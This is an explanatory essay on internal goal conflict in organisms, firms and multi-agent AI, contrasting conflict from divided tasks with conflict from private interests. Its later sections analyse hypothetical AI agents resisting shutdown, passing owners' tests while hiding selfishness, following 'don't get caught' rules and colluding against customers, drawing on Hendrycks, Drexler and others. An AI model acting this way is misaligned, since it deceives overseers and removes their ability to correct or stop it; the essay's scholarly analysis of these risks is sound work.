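If genes and cells can gain by cheating, it is puzzling that organisms work as well as they do. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren call this the paradox of the organism (*Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, 2023). A body appears to act for a single purpose, although selfish genes and cancer cells may erode it from within. The paradox also matters for Okasha's account of agency, which requires unity of purpose. *The paradox of the organism* (Ågren and Patten, 2025) collects essays on the subject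 by biologists and philosophers, including one in which Okasha compares internal conflict in genomes and in persons.

Biologists successfully predict animal behaviour by assuming that individuals maximize their own reproduction, even though selfish genes are common. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* offers one explanation, comparing the genome to a parliament in which selfish genes are outnumbered. When a gene like *Segregation Distorter* reduces the number of offspring its carriers have, thousands of other genes are passed on less often, and a mutation in any of them that suppresses the selfish gene can spread. The more harm the selfish gene does, the greater the benefit of suppressing it.

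This works best when the rest of the genome is on one side. *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014) argues that the rest of the genome may be divided in dealings between relatives, because genes from the mother and genes from the father have different interests. It suggests thinking of the organism as an arbiter among these interests.

Survivorship is another, simpler reason to expect little conflict in the organisms we see. Patten, in *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, raises the possibility that internal conflict sometimes breaks a collective up. If so, the surviving organisms are a biased sample, and we can infer less from their harmony about how often such unions succeed. Definitions may add to the bias. Clarke (2013) proposes defining biological individuals partly by mechanisms such as policing. Under that definition, a collective too divided to police itself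 would hardly count as an individual.

### Objections to treating genes as agents

Some biologists object to the vocabulary of interests and cheating. In a 2006 review of a book on genetic conflict, the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth wrote that genes "do not 'want' anything" and that evolution is a mechanical change in the frequency of variants. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls thinking in terms of little agents a trap, because even people who mean it as a metaphor can find it hard to stop. Lucy Sullivan objected more fiercely to phrases such as "murderous mitochondrion" and wanted neutral words such as "incompatibility" instead.

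Ågren and Patten find serious errors in Sullivan's account of the science but accept that talk of agents can distract from the biology. As a compromise, they propose that biologists use it to find a hypothesis and then test the hypothesis with a mathematical model of gene frequencies. For example, Haig developed his theory of growth in the womb by asking what each parent's copy of a gene would gain. Population geneticists later confirmed with models that natural selection can favour different activity in the two copies. Most of the data fit Haig's predictions.

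The male-sterile plants pass this test, because the claim that mitochondria and nuclear genes have opposed interests can be expressed as two counts, 1.2 against 1 for mitochondria and 1.2 against 2 for nuclear genes. But the counts show only which way selection pushes each gene while sterile plants are rare. They don't predict how many females a population will end up with, which also depends on how much restorers reduce fitness and how often plants fertilize themselves. Nguyen and colleagues had to simulate all of this, generation by generation, before they could compare the theory with the populations they had surveyed.

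## How to tell the two causes apart

Managers who want to repair a divided system need to know why it is divided, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about the other, or make it worse. Four tests can help them find out:

| Test | Conflict from modularization | Conflict from private interests |
|---|---|---|
| Give every part the whole goal and all the information | Ends | Remains |
| Ask which came first | The goal came first, and someone made the parts to serve it | The agents, or their interests, came first |
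| Ask what each part would seek if the system dissolved | Nothing in particular | The same thing it wanted before |
| Offer a payment, or divide the tasks better | A better division settles it | A payment may settle it |

Each test can mislead, and they can disagree when both causes are at work.

### Sharing the goal and the information

Giving both departments *V* as their target ended the quarrel over engineers, whereas Clara and Dan slacked even though they had the whole goal and all the facts. To see why, suppose that part *i* tries to maximize

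*g*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ,

where *g*ᵢ is the value of its assigned target and *b*ᵢ is the value of its private interest. If a conflict comes only from modularization, every *b*ᵢ is zero. Once each part has the whole goal in place of its own target, all the parts rank the options in the same order, so with the same information they agree on the best one. In a coalition, *b*ᵢ survives the change. Ben can know everything about the delivery firm and want it to prosper, and an overpriced service will still bring money to his garage.

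A company can try this on a single decision. Managers could show the figures for both departments to the heads of purchasing and repair, promise to judge them both on total cost, and ask them which door seal to buy.

The test has to change what a part is told and judged on without changing its other motives. This is easy with people, since a memo from the managers won't stop Ben from caring about his garage. But a programmer who replaces a program's entire objective removes *b*ᵢ along with *g*ᵢ, so the conflict ends regardless of which one caused it.

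Information can also stop a fight between agents whose interests are opposed. Hendrycks lists misinformation among the causes of war, because a side that overrates its strength asks for too much. Suppose two partners dispute a business worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 10. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. If they learn that their chances are even, each expects only 40, and both would prefer many possible divisions to a fight. But each partner would still rather have a share of 60 than a share of 40. By contrast, the two engineering departments, once they both had *V* as their target, would care which of them got more engineers only insofar as it affected the machine.

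Members of a coalition can't be relied on to share all their information when asked. Hendrycks gives the example of employers who hide what they are willing to pay and job seekers who exaggerate their experience. Agents that want only the same result have no such reason to mislead one another, so deliberate concealment is a sign of private interests.

### Which came first

In modularization, somebody creates the parts to serve an existing goal, whereas in a coalition the members, or at least their interests, exist first. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar distinction in a comment on his essay *Coalitional agency*, where he credits Scott Garrabrant with persuading him that he had conflated two ideas. One is that a large agent has obligations to the interests of agents that already exist. The other is that large agents grow from the bottom up, by merging smaller ones, rather than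 from the top down, by creating new subagents.

MIRI gives three obvious reasons why someone might build an agent whose parts work against each other: subgoals, pointers and search. It doesn't include merging agents that already had interests, because it is discussing how to design one system.

The two causes differ in whether the interest behind the conflict came before the assignment. The order is easy to misread, because everyone who works in a purchasing department was alive before the department existed. A buyer whose brother makes seals had an interest in seals before the assignment, while a buyer who picks cheap seals only to meet a price target did not.

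### What each part would seek alone

An assigned target matters because someone assigned it, while a private interest doesn't depend on the system at all. The purchasing staff would stop trying to cut the average price of parts by a tenth if the washing-machine company closed, but Ben would still want customers for his garage if the delivery firm did.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017) considers what happens when a coalition fails to form. If two nations can't agree on how a powerful AI system they might jointly own should act, they may build competing systems instead, and under time pressure each would have less opportunity to make its own safe. Similarly, a couple who can't agree on how to instruct one household robot might buy two, and the robots would then continue their owners' conflict. In both cases, the parties would still have different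 aims after the joint project failed.

The two causes differ in what a part would seek, whether or not it could get it. A plant's mitochondria cannot live alone, but their interest in seeds over pollen does not come from the plant. A program can also mislead an observer, because if nobody switches it off, it may keep pursuing a subgoal after the company that assigned it has closed.

### Payment or a better division of tasks

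Suppose Ben's garage overcharges the firm by 5,000 a year, and queues there cost the firm another 3,000 in late deliveries. Switching to a cheaper, quicker garage would save the firm 8,000. The firm could pay Ben 6,000 to accept the change, which is 1,000 more than he would lose, and still have 2,000 for him and Anna to share.

No such deal exists with the buyers, whose only gain from cheap seals is meeting their target. Suppose a cheap seal saves 2 on each machine but adds 5 to the average repair bill. If the managers charge repairs to the purchasing budget, the buyers will see a loss of 3 instead of a saving of 2, and will switch back without being paid to.

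This is the least reliable of the tests. Payments also fail in many coalitions. Hendrycks cites the Munich Agreement, in which Britain and France tried to avoid war by letting Germany annex parts of Czechoslovakia, but Hitler wanted more. A reorganization can also calm a quarrel between members with private interests, as it did when Motorola separated its divisions.

### The wrong remedy

Treating the buyers as disloyal would not fix the washing machines. If the managers watched for bribes, the buyers would still choose the same seals to meet their target, and so would any new buyers who replaced them. A larger bonus for cutting prices would make the problem worse, because the buyers would look even harder for cheap parts.

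Treating Ben as badly informed could also backfire, because the openness that would help a team with one goal can show him how much he can overcharge. Suppose he and Anna split the firm's 100,000 equally, and Anna tells him that she could earn only 30,000 alone. Each 1,000 he adds to the garage bill costs him 500 as a partner and brings him 1,000 as the garage owner. He now knows that he can overcharge by up to 40,000 before Anna's half falls below what she could earn alone.

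### The disputes at OpenAI

Hendrycks gives only a sentence or so to each of the three leadership disputes at OpenAI.

The 2017 power struggle, which ended with Elon Musk's exit and Sam Altman as the main leader, looks most like a conflict within a coalition. Both rivals had careers before OpenAI existed, and neither was created to do part of its work. A better division of tasks would probably not have settled their dispute, because they disagreed about who should be in charge of dividing them.

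The 2020 disagreements at OpenAI are harder to classify. Some employees left to found Anthropic, so they had aims that didn't depend on OpenAI. However, accounts of the split describe a disagreement about how seriously to take the danger that AI could devastate civilization, and people who want the same outcome can disagree about that. If the two sides differed only in their beliefs, enough shared evidence might have ended the dispute, and a payment would not have addressed its cause. If they also wanted different things, or wanted control for themselves, evidence alone would not have ended it.

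The best-documented dispute is the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Fan and Nguyen report that OpenAI dismissed him on 17 November, saying a review had found he was "not consistently candid" with the board. According to the London Review of Books' *Alignment Problems*, Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, pressed the board to reverse its decision. Talks with Altman over the weekend failed, and on Monday news broke that he and several colleagues would start a new AI project at Microsoft. He soon returned to OpenAI, and the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* credits both Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace with bringing him back.

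Within three days, Altman and his colleagues had shown what they would do if they no longer worked for OpenAI. Their outside option also gave them power over the board, much as Clara gained power over her partners when only she understood the program. The board's complaint about Altman's candour, if it was justified, suggests that the conflict came from private interests or a serious difference of opinion, and not just from the board's lack of information, because a chief executive who wanted exactly what the board wanted would have had little reason to withhold anything. In the statement that Fan and Nguyen quote, the board did not specify what he withheld.

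Modularization may also have contributed. OpenAI's non-profit board oversaw a business that had to raise money for the mission, a subgoal that leaves out most of the mission itself. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* takes Altman's reinstatement as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted far from its original commitments. Such drift could have come from the subgoal replacing the mission, or from investors and employees with their own financial interests. The two causes would call for different remedies, and these accounts don't show which mattered more.

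### When both causes are at work

The head of purchasing who wants a larger staff has both a bad target and a private interest. Suppose her managers could compare what the company would lose each year with and without each fault:

| | Bad target | Corrected target |
|---|---|---|
| She wants a larger staff | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| She has no private interest | 50,000 | 0 |

If the managers correct the target first, the loss falls by 40,000, and they'll blame her ambition for the remaining 20,000. If they deal with her ambition first, the loss falls by only 10,000, and they'll blame the target for the remaining 50,000. The order matters because both faults lead her to choose the same cheap seals, so removing one leaves the other in place. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, assigns 45,000 to the target and 15,000 to her ambition. But that average is a convention, and there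 is no fact about how much each fault "really" cost. The managers can still tell that they should start with the target.

A department's staff can also acquire an interest in its survival. The washing-machine company created the purchasing department to serve an existing goal, so the department began as a product of modularization. Years later, its staff may defend it to keep their jobs. By the definition used here, they then belong to a coalition, because they have interests apart from the group's. Knowing the department's origin may help the company avoid creating others like it, but the remedy depends on what the staff want now.

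A purchasing department has to exist to buy parts, so it can be hard to tell whether it wants to survive as an end in itself. To find out, the managers could propose a change that would serve the company better but eliminate the department, such as handing all its work to an outside buyer. If the figures were sound, a department that cared only about the company's goal would support the proposal, while one that wanted to survive for its own sake would dispute the figures or ask for another review.

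The trial-and-error search that MIRI warns about can produce a similar mixture. The resulting subsystem has a goal that nobody brought in from outside, but that better instructions might not remove.

The same question applies to groups of AI agents. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes teams that work towards a common goal and can act in misaligned ways as a group, even though each agent has had alignment training. Modularization could still be the cause, because loyal buyers can also harm their company. An experimenter could test for it by giving every agent the whole goal and everything the others know.

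### One agent with several goals

A single person can have conflicting goals without belonging to a coalition or having a badly divided task. Muraven gives the example of someone who wants both to explore and to be safe. No fact would reconcile these wishes, so the conflict would remain even if all the information were shared, and by that test alone the person would look like a coalition. The other tests are more helpful, because the wish to explore can't leave to join someone else or receive a payment that doesn't also benefit the wish for safety.

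According to Muraven, people tend to pursue a goal they value highly and expect to reach, but habit, reminders in their surroundings, and whether the outcome seems close also matter. They suppress their other goals in the meantime. They switch when they have reached the goal, when something blocks it, or when a more important opportunity appears. Suppressing a goal also becomes more tiring over time, which prevents them from pursuing any one goal forever.

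Without such controls, an agent may undo its own work by moving towards one goal until another falls behind, then moving back. This resembles two departments working against each other, except that all the gains and losses fall to one agent.

Muraven recommends modelling each of an artificial agent's goals as an independent agent inside one decision-making body. That might be a good design, but it would have some of the problems of a coalition. If each goal had its own program, with its own memory and means of acting, one program could hide information from the others.

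### Describing a coalition as one agent

If one mind can be modelled as a coalition, a critic may ask why a coalition can't be modelled as one mind. Let *U*₁ and *U*₂ be the utilities of two members, meaning numbers that measure how much each wants every possible outcome. The critic can treat the whole coalition as a single agent that maximizes

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ show how much each member counts. On this view, Anna and Ben's firm is one agent with two goals, and the distinction between the two causes of conflict is only a choice of words.

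The critic can appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states it for an agent, such as a robot or a corporation, acting for several principals. A policy specifies what the agent does after everything it might observe. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. According to the theorem, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with weights that never change.

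We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its average utility for Anna on one axis and for Ben on the other. Because the agent can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape with no dents. At any Pareto-optimal point, a straight line can touch the edge of the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

The theorem assumes that each principal judges a risky policy by its average utility, that the agent can randomize, and that the principals agree about how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. It also assumes that the agent carries out the policy it receives. In an ordinary coalition, the members have to carry out the plan themselves, and each can depart from it.

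That last point matters most for goal conflict, because members who depart from the plan often reach a result that is not Pareto-optimal. Clara and Dan each work at 1 when both would be better off at 2. With a weight of *w* on Clara and 1 − *w* on Dan, the weighted sum is highest at efforts of 1/*w* and 1/(1 − *w*). At least one of these is always 2 or more, so no choice of weights gives efforts of 1 for both. The critic could invent another function that is highest at whatever the pair do, but such a function can be made to fit any behaviour after the event, so it predicts nothing.

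Even when a weighted sum fits, it doesn't explain where the weights come from. If a rival offered Ben more money, he could demand a larger share of the firm, and his weight would rise. Someone who knew only the old weights could not have predicted this.

### Members with different beliefs

Critch and Russell show that fixed weights also fail when members hold different beliefs. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, neither of whom has seen it. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green.

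If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy because it is in effect a bet that each expects to win.

A robot with fixed weights cannot follow it. Let *r* be the weight on Alice. Giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and cutting it in half scores 20. Whatever colour the cake is, the robot gives everything to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, everything to Alice if *r* is above 2/3, and half to each in between. The robot could break the ties at exactly 1/3 and 2/3 according to the colour, but either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

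A Pareto-optimal agent must therefore update the weights after each observation, multiplying each member's weight by the probability that member had given to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The ratio is then nine to one, so Alice gets the whole cake. The agent must also use each member's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that member.

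The shift can be large over several months. Suppose Anna thinks demand has a 60 per cent chance of rising each month, and Ben thinks the chance is 40 per cent. Each month that demand rises, the ratio of her weight to his is multiplied by 1.5. After five such months in a row, an agent that weighted them equally at first would give Anna about 88 per cent of the weight.

This result refutes the simple version of the redescription but allows a more complicated one. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy is also the best policy for a single imaginary agent that doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In one world Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, and in the other the same is true of Bob. The critic can still speak of one agent, but it is an odd agent that infers from the colour of a cake whose happiness matters.

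The real Bob is standing in front of a red cake and would much rather have half of it, so he might try to stop the robot. The imaginary agent has no losing member who might do this. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if the members still uphold them after learning who has won. They leave the case where members keep some control over the agent to later work.

Members can also differ in patience. Suppose Anna values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, and Ben at 50 per cent. A plan that weights them equally today gives income two years from now a weight of 0.81 for Anna and 0.25 for Ben. If their agent reset the weights to equal two years later, it would abandon the plan. To follow the plan, it has to remember how long ago the plan began. The title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*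 (2023) states the general claim. A Markovian reward depends only on the present situation, so it cannot take that elapsed time into account.

### Committees and incomplete preferences

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, goes further in *Why Subagents?* and argues that some consistent systems have no ordinary utility function. Imagine a two-person committee that changes its pizza order only when both members agree. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other cares only about getting mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. But it won't swap mushroom for pepperoni, or pepperoni for mushroom.

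The committee isn't indifferent between the two toppings, because an indifferent agent would accept a free swap. A weighted sum can express indifference or a preference for one topping, but not a preference for whichever topping the committee already has. Nobody can exploit the committee, though, because its preferences contain no cycles.

Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. His main real example is markets. At the same prices, a market can hold different investments depending on which traders have become rich, and the traders will never agree to simply redistribute their wealth. He leaves open how to extend the result to uncertain outcomes.

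The argument also makes it harder to prove that a system is a coalition. A committee can represent so many kinds of preferences that finding one that fits a person or a program doesn't show that the system has separate members. The two members in the pizza example could be two people sharing a meal or one person's habits. To find out which, we would have to look for members that could act or want things separately.

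### Agents as coalitions of goals

In Ngo's view, agents may normally be coalitions. He assumes that an agent's goals understand their situation and bargain with a further goal of making them all more systematic. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining power and whether agreements hold, but they do not dominate the result. An early goal may keep its influence long after other goals have become more sophisticated, as childhood goals do in adults. Ngo's other examples include the United States, which began as a coalition of states.

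He raises objections to each assumption himself. The idea that whole AI systems understand their situation is speculative, and the idea that their goals do is even more speculative. Training may change an AI's goals without giving those goals any chance to bargain. If nobody enforces agreements, a later version of an agent may break an earlier version's promises. He calls the whole picture speculative and vague.

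If Ngo is right, the difference between one agent and a coalition is a matter of degree. Knowing where a conflict came from would still be useful, because the remedies would differ. He notes that a coalition may need reorganizing from time to time, but that its members have trouble trusting a reorganization from the top to serve their interests. A manager who only needs to correct a target doesn't have that problem.

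Ngo later helped develop a mathematical version in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025). The paper represents an agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes, and treats the outcomes the agent considers likely as those it favours. A member's welfare is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. To combine members, the paper multiplies their probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A member benefits from joining if its welfare is higher when outcomes follow the combined probabilities than when they follow its own.

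With only two possible outcomes, members who disagree can never all benefit, because the combined probability lies between theirs and moves at least one of them away from the outcome it favours. With three outcomes, they can all benefit. Suppose two members both give outcome A a probability of 80 per cent. One gives B 19 per cent and C 1 per cent, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the combination gives A about 90 per cent and B and C about 5 per cent each. Each member's welfare rises from about −0.54 to −0.51, because it gains more from the extra chance of A than it loses from the outcome it dislikes.

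But Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no positive weights would make every member better off. So even a theory that builds agents out of subagents allows for parts with no common interest in forming an agent. The theory is less helpful for finding real subagents, because it can treat any suitable set of probabilities as a member, whether or not anything in the system acts on those probabilities separately.

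Despite their divisions, people and organizations mostly act as if they had one goal. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* suggests that on any particular decision, only a few subagents may both care about the result and have enough influence to block it, so only those few would need to agree. When the delivery firm plans its routes, sets its prices or hires a driver, it behaves much like a single owner who wants a profit. An observer who thinks of it that way will predict most of its decisions correctly, except where it sends its vans for servicing.

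## Where AI agents could get interests of their own

A company that runs several AI agents usually sets them all up to do its own work, so they are more like a purchasing department than a coalition of people with different interests. The coalition account applies to them only if they have something like private interests. An agent could get such interests from the person or company it serves, from its training, or from selection that favours agents that are good at spreading. These possibilities rest on very different assumptions.

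### Agents that serve different principals

Suppose Clara and Dan each hand their programming to an AI agent that does exactly what its owner would want. Effort now means computing time, which the owner pays for, and the two owners still split the income equally. Both agents stop at an effort of 1, as Clara did, so the partnership still earns 4 instead of 8 even though the agents are perfectly obedient.

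This conflict requires only that agents serve their principals and that the principals' interests differ. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in their Cooperative AI Foundation report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that aligning agents with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. Better alignment could make the conflict worse. For example, if Clara's agent paid less attention to her costs, it might work at 2.

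The software can be very simple. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Nobody would buy it at that price, so neither seller gained.

These are conflicts of private interests by the tests for telling the two causes apart. Clara and Dan wanted money before their agents existed, and each agent would keep serving its owner if the partnership ended. The owners could tell both agents to maximize the pair's joint payoff, and the agents would then work at 2. But each owner would gain by secretly changing the instructions back.

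Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI could also help people settle such disputes by searching a wider range of possible agreements, checking that the parties keep them, or mediating. They add that people in conflict may instead adopt AI to get an advantage over their rivals.

### Goals acquired in training

Training could leave an agent with a goal that nobody assigned. Eric Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) describes one way this might happen. Language models learn from text by and about people, who value their own survival and pursue money and power, and a model can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts it to. Drexler also mentions training in which a system learns by acting in an environment, and designs that keep a goal active for a long time.

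An agent that says it wants to survive only when a user gives it that role is playing a part and has no private interest in surviving. The coalition account applies only if a private goal persists from one task to the next and affects what the agent does when that goal conflicts with the shared one. Drexler notes that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. He thinks that learned patterns depend more on context than an animal's drives do, and that developers can change them more easily.

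An assigned goal can also produce further goals. According to the instrumental convergence argument, an agent with almost any final goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it succeed. Drexler accepts this but stresses that it applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that merely reason about them.

An agent's interest in staying switched on could come from either of the two causes. The agent might resist being switched off only because it could not then finish its task. If its operators redefined the task to include stopping on request and the resistance ended, the problem would have been in the assignment. If the agent kept resisting, it would have an interest of its own, wherever that interest came from.

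### The argument from selection

Hendrycks argues that AI agents may become selfish even if nobody trains them to be. He set out the argument in a 2023 paper with the same title as his lecture slides, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In outline, it runs:

1. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.
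2. AI agents will meet these conditions.
3. Competition between companies and between states may weaken safety measures until selection, more than the designers' intentions, determines which agents spread.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the special circumstances in which it favours altruism are unlikely to hold between AI agents and people.
5. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

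The conditions in the first premise come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Genes are not part of these conditions or of the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support. AI development seems to meet the conditions easily. Companies want different agents for different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and imitate whatever sells. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse the data and methods that worked before.

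Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. This is the same sense in which a gene has an interest in being passed on. He imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in its owner's daily business that switching it off would be inconvenient. Owners will get rid of the first more often.

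Suppose companies start with equal numbers of agents that are easy to switch off and agents that are hard to switch off. Every year they retire 20 per cent of the easy ones and 5 per cent of the hard ones, and fill the gaps by copying the remaining agents in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of hard to easy grows each year by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. After ten years, about 85 per cent of the agents are hard to switch off, although no company set out to buy agents like that.

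Weak rules can spread in the same way. Hendrycks compares an agent that must not break the law with one that must not "get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so its owner will sometimes earn more, and rivals may copy it.

Hendrycks's argument depends mostly on the claim about competition, because designers who kept control could reject selfish agents. He supports the claim with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that perform far better but nobody fully understands. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they have been choosing selfish systems, since a system can be opaque without doing anything to preserve itself.

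### Breeding under human direction

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, because dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses the survivors.

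Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. For AI, this means people decide which systems to develop, copy and release. Suppose the companies in the example began testing for agents that are hard to switch off, and retired 30 per cent of them each year instead of 5. The ratio of hard to easy agents would be multiplied by 0.70/0.80 each year, and after ten years only about 21 per cent of the agents would be hard to switch off. The agents would still vary and resemble their predecessors, but the companies' choices would reverse the result.

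Competition doesn't have to make those choices worse. Aviation and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries, which Boudry and Friederich credit partly to regulation and, for airlines, to passengers who care about safety. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. But breeders shaped crops and animals for centuries without understanding heredity.

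However, the comparison with breeders is weak in one respect. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but an agent that behaved well whenever its owners were checking would pass their tests even if it were selfish. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that human selection acts only on "external and visible characters", and Hendrycks points out that an AI system can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good reply if selection is the only possible source of selfishness. But if an agent had already learned from imitating people to value its own survival, its owners' tests could let that goal spread.

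Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since an army could breed it for lethality, as people have bred dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Their disagreement with him is therefore largely about whether people will keep control of the copying.

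Boudry and Friederich wrote that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 on its own, but *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes AI systems as having a substantial and growing role in designing their successors. According to the paper, people will probably decide, at least at first, which systems get computing resources and so which lineages grow. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems in charge of their own development would plan it, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But planning by people is reassuring because they would select for obedience, while an AI that chose its successors for its own purposes would already have private interests.

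*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more confidently than Boudry and Friederich that there is no need to worry about AI systems wanting to dominate humanity, because people select them for usefulness and so make them submissive. In the mathematical model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), however, behaviour that benefits people slows an AI system's immediate reproduction but can strengthen people's ability to support AI. Selection can then favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either would alone.

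### What AI systems do not inherit

Drexler objects that selection acts on different things in animals and in AI. An animal that dies before breeding passes nothing on, so all animal drives and abilities evolved in creatures that kept themselves alive. Machine learning adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on a set of tasks. Developers also choose designs, data and training methods by how well the resulting models perform. None of these steps rewards a system for continuing to exist. Even a bad intermediate version is useful, because training uses its errors to adjust the parameters.

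A company can also start a copy of a model for one task and stop it afterwards, or combine dozens of models in one product, so the work can continue without any individual system lasting. Drexler concludes that survival drives do not emerge by default, though he accepts that some training methods and designs could produce them. He expects more harm from systems that are too good at giving people what they seem to want.

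He also argues that pessimists carry the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, whereas he needs to show only that some designs stay under control. This doesn't answer Hendrycks's claim about which designs will win when companies compete, because a safe design could exist and still lose.

Drexler's preferred design divides a large job among AI systems that draft plans, evaluate them, carry out limited tasks and monitor the results, while people make the main decisions. These systems might have no interests of their own. But because the design divides one goal into parts, it could still fail as the washing-machine company did, if a system kept to its limited task and damaged something the task left out.

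Boudry and Friederich's reply concerns only selection, and they explicitly set instrumental convergence aside. Drexler's reply covers selection and gives some reason to expect that goals acquired in training will be weaker and easier to change than animal drives. Neither reply removes the conflict between Clara's agent and Dan's. Even if developers have bred Clara's agent to please her and it has no wish to survive, it will still stop at an effort of 1, because that suits her.

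### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by the agents' incentives and by whether people want them to cooperate. Their categories only partly match the two causes of goal conflict:

| Failure | What happens | Matching cause |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Neither |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Modularization or private interests |
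| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people want them to compete | Neither |

Miscoordination differs from modularization, though both often arise when one principal uses several agents. Hammond and colleagues count agents as having the same goal only if they rank all outcomes identically. The engineering departments that had to maximize *x* and *y* ranked outcomes differently, so their quarrel counts as a conflict. Once both departments had *V* as their goal, they could still miscoordinate because only one of them knew how many engineers were available. Agents can also miscoordinate because they follow different conventions. A model that had learned American driving rules and another that had learned Indian ones failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations.

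The category of conflict covers both causes because it describes the incentives agents have, regardless of how they got them. A company that found its agents in conflict would still have to work out whether to correct their targets or deal with their private interests.

Hammond and colleagues also define conflict differently from Hendrycks. They use the word when agents' goals partly overlap and the outcome isn't Pareto-optimal. If Ben's garage overcharges the delivery firm by 5,000, the money moves to Ben, and no alternative would help Anna without hurting him. Hammond and colleagues wouldn't call this a conflict, although the firm earns less and Hendrycks would. The 3,000 the firm loses to queues at the garage is a conflict by both definitions, because Anna and Ben could share the saving.

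Agents that collude cooperate with each other at the expense of people outside the coalition. If the pricing agents of two shops share the goal of keeping prices high, their customers pay more. Measures that help agents trust one another could therefore reduce conflict in one setting and encourage collusion in another.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. Agents with the same goal can coordinate by having one announce its plan and the others follow it. But conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals.

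### Misalignment within and between entities

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* sorts misalignment by whether it arises within one entity or between several. An entity is anything that can set goals, which can include an AI system if its behaviour is goal-directed enough. The paper also distinguishes vertical misalignment, where a lower-level goal undermines a higher one, from horizontal misalignment between goals at the same level.

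Vertical misalignment within one entity can be a purely technical fault. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software used imperial units where the mission needed metric ones. The paper's example of vertical misalignment between entities is a delivery driver who steals the goods and the truck. Its example of horizontal misalignment is a hypothetical company where one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output.

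Misalignment within an entity usually comes from modularization, and misalignment between entities often comes from private interests, but there are exceptions. The two managers are separate entities, yet both may care only about the targets that the company gave them. If so, better targets would end the pointless hiring and firing. Similarly, an AI agent that can set its own goals would be an entity, but it might still set only goals that serve its assignment.

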